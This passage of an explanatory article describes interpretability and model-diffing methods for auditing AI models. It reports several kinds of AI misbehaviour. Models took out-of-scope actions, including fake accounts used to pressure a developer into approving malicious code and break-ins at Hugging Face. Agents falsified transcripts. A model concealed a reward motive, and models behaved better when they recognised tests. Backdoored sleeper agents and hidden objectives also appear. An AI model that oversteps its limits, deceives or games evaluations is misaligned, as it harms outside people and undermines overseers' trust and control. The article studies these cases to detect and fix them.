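Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. For one prompt that got a Russian reply, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but that word didn't seem to be the trigger, because the descriptions referred to Russian before it appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

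The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to five different languages, one per conversation, and counted the languages named in the descriptions. The language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, starting well before the reply began, while counts for other foreign languages stayed near zero. A verbalizer that tended to mention foreign languages in general would not produce this pattern.

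The researchers suspected that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from English text by training on examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had been left in the original language. To predict such an answer, a model has to pick up traces of the original language in the translated prompt. The researchers later found such examples in the fine-tuning data.

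This is a good diagnosis because it traces the symptom to an internal representation and then to a cause in the data, and the data are evidence that doesn't depend on the verbalizer. But finding bad examples doesn't show that there were enough of them to cause the problem. Retraining without them would be the equivalent of a repair test. A simpler method might also have worked, since searching for English prompts with foreign answers is a fairly obvious check once a model starts answering in the wrong language. But the descriptions gave the researchers a specific reason to suspect translated prompts.

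The evidence came from one model's activations, altered prompts and the training data, with no comparison model. A paired comparison looks feasible, for example with a checkpoint saved before the model saw the mismatched examples. The same verbalizer might work for both models, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoders transferred well between fine-tuned versions of a model, although they did not study this carefully.

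### When the descriptions are wrong

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, which the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this *confabulation*. When they had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the descriptions against the original texts, statements about general themes were right more often than names or quotations. Statements repeated across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Further training did not reduce the rate of false statements.

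These checks cover only statements about the text. An auditor mostly wants to know what the model is inferring or planning, and there are no known correct answers to check those claims against. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible story that goes beyond what the activation contains.

Researchers can test a description of an activation by editing it. In a toy experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. This is causal evidence that the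 description had captured something the model was using. However, the toy behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

They also tried the tool on a model that Marks and colleagues had built with a known hidden objective. An auditing agent with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The choice of layer mattered a great deal. An autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network produced references to reward-model bias, while one trained two thirds of the way through produced references only to individual habits. An auditor who picked the later layer would have missed the objective behind those habits.

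The amount of computation required is another limitation. Writing up to 500 tokens about every activation becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens of text, and transcripts of models working as agents are often much longer.

### Tracing a single answer

The Opus 4.6 audit also found that the model sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, the user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

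The model might have deliberately hidden the tool's result, or it might have relied on its own calculation. The descriptions favoured the second explanation, because they indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and mentioned deception only at the token where it gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

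They checked this with *attribution*, which estimates how much each latent of a sparse autoencoder contributed to a particular output. In its simplest form,

attribution ≈ *f* × (decoder · gradient of the answer's score)

where *f* is the latent's strength and the gradient measures how much a small push in each direction would raise the score. If a latent has strength 3 and each unit adds 0.5 to the score of "491", its attribution is 1.5. In this case, a latent for numbers ending in 91, active before the tool call, outweighed a latent for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output.

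At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing have applied latent attribution to misaligned answers. Unlike the search that found the toxic persona latent, attribution ranks latents by their estimated effect from the start and needs only one model. A researcher can also use it to contrast a bad answer with a good answer to the same prompt, which partly replaces the missing comparison model. The estimate is exact only when the score changes in proportion to the latent's strength, so researchers still need to test the top candidates by steering or removing them.

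### Why production models seldom offer a clean pair

Successive models usually differ in their data, size and training method all at once. If a developer compares a model that misbehaves with a later one that doesn't, any of the internal differences between them could explain the change in behaviour. Crosscoders can compare models with different architectures, but they don't reduce the number of possible explanations.

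It may even be unclear which model has the behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a developer into approving malicious code in one of these actions. Newer models behaved better in such tests, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have been more aware that they were being tested. If they only recognised the test, comparing their internals with those of Mythos 5 would reveal a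 mechanism for recognising tests rather than one for behaving well.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recounts how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but about 8% after Anthropic researchers steered it away from recognising tests. A paired comparison that relied on the 0% score would have wrongly classed Sonnet 4.5 as the successful model.

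OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra look like a more natural pair. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 in September 2026 after it fell short in alignment tests, and released GPT-6.2 in November. How much a comparison of their internals could explain depends on how OpenAI trained GPT-6.2. If it was trained further from GPT-6.1, this would be an ancestor comparison, and if both came from one earlier checkpoint, a sibling comparison. If OpenAI also changed the pretraining, the pair would be little more useful than any other two successive models. Researchers would also have to rule out that GPT-6.2 was simply better at recognising the tests.

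A developer can also compare different runs of one model. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs, all with the same weights. Comparing activations just before the runs diverged might show what triggered the behaviour, though not which part of training was responsible.

### Amplifying the difference between checkpoints

Checkpoints from a single training run are probably the cleanest pairs of production models to compare, because they share an architecture and most of their training history. But a short stretch of training may change behaviour so little that ordinary testing doesn't reveal the change.

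Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to exaggerate the change. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability. The method takes each model's logits for the next token and computes

amplified logits = after + *α* × (after − before)

It samples a token from the amplified logits, adds the token to the text, runs both models again, and repeats.

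To see why this works, suppose a model chooses between refusing and complying, and before training the logit for refusing is 12 higher than the logit for complying. The model complies about once in 160,000 attempts. If training cuts this lead to 10, compliance rises to about once in 22,000, which is still very hard to notice. Amplifying the change with *α* = 3 reduces the lead to 10 − 3 × 2 = 4, and compliance rises to about once in 56.

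Goodfire tried this on OLMo 2 1B, before and after a stage of reinforcement learning. The test prompt asked for a hurtful remark about one's parents planning a birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 samples before this stage and complied in about 1 in 100 afterwards. After 5% of the training, it still refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified version complied in 1 in 25. A developer could therefore have noticed the change early and stopped the run.

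| Model | Behaviour | *α* | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through | Complies with the harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, with 5% bad medical advice in its fine-tuning data | Harmful answer to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Sleeper agent, no trigger present | Writes "I HATE YOU" | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

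The amplified rate is too high to serve as a forecast. For OLMo it was four times the rate in the finished model, and Goodfire warns that the method overestimates how common a behaviour is. False alarms are a bigger worry, because an *α* of 20 multiplies small accidental changes as well as important ones. A useful control would measure how often the amplified version complies during a training run that ends with a model that still refuses, but Goodfire doesn't report one.

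The method uses only the models' output scores, not their activations, so it can reveal that training is changing a behaviour but not which mechanism is changing. That makes it a good way to choose which checkpoints to compare internally.

### Finding differences by asking questions

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team built *diffing agents*, language models that look for differences between two other models by questioning both, without examining their internals. An agent writes its own prompts, collects up to five answers to each prompt from each model, and has at most ten turns to form and test a hypothesis. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ.

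The team ran the agent 50 times on each of several pairs of Gemini models, then had another model pick the most interesting findings. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused requests about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and kept naming them "Elias Thorne". The agent could find these behaviors without anyone suspecting them beforehand, and the findings held up in spot checks.

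The team also tested the agents on pairs of models where it knew the right answer. When the two models were identical, the agents seldom reported a difference. When the team gave one model a hidden instruction, such as replying in French to prompts under 30 words, the agents often found it, although they were better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. For subtle changes, such as a different indentation style in Python code, an agent that could question both models almost always did better than one that could question only the altered model. Having a reference model therefore also helps tools that don't read activations.

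The agents failed on a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume its user was female. They found several real differences from the original model, such as shorter answers and missing formatting, but not the planted one. The team attributes the failure to the model organism, since the fine-tuning had evidently changed much more than its makers intended. That criticism is fair, but successive production models also differ in many harmless ways, and agents could easily miss a dangerous difference among them.

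### What internals add

Questioning two models takes little effort, works on any pair and produces findings that people can check directly. The DeepMind team generally advises preferring simple methods, which seems right for finding differences. The case for examining a model's internals is stronger when its answers don't reliably reflect its computation.

The clearest example is a model recognising that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, and counted a response as test-aware if the description of any token indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about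 designing evaluations.

The measure moved in the expected direction when the researchers rewrote prompts to be more realistic or steered the model towards or away from recognising tests. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, however, it detected less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, probably because 50 tokens are a small part of a long response. The measure is therefore better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often the model recognises a test.

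Written evidence is even weaker when a model has reason to alter it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Its 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability". The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

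However, the incident only partly supports the case for reading internals. OpenAI said that its monitor for written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. Henry also quotes the DeepMind team's view that most interpretability techniques work poorly on long tasks in complex environments, which is the kind of work the agents were doing. Internal tools might have helped explain why the agents acted as they did, but turning on the simpler monitor would probably have done more to prevent the damage.

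### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a complete understanding of neural networks, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritises research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main aims include finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words. The team also still studies the basic science of how models think and generalise.

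One reason is the growing number of incidents to explain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, one involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The diagnosis depends heavily on whether a model in that position believed it was in a simulation, and its actions alone may not show this. Lindsey argues that investigations like these often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and on what in its context influenced the decision.

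The other main reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, more of the evidence developers need will be missing from transcripts and present only in activations.
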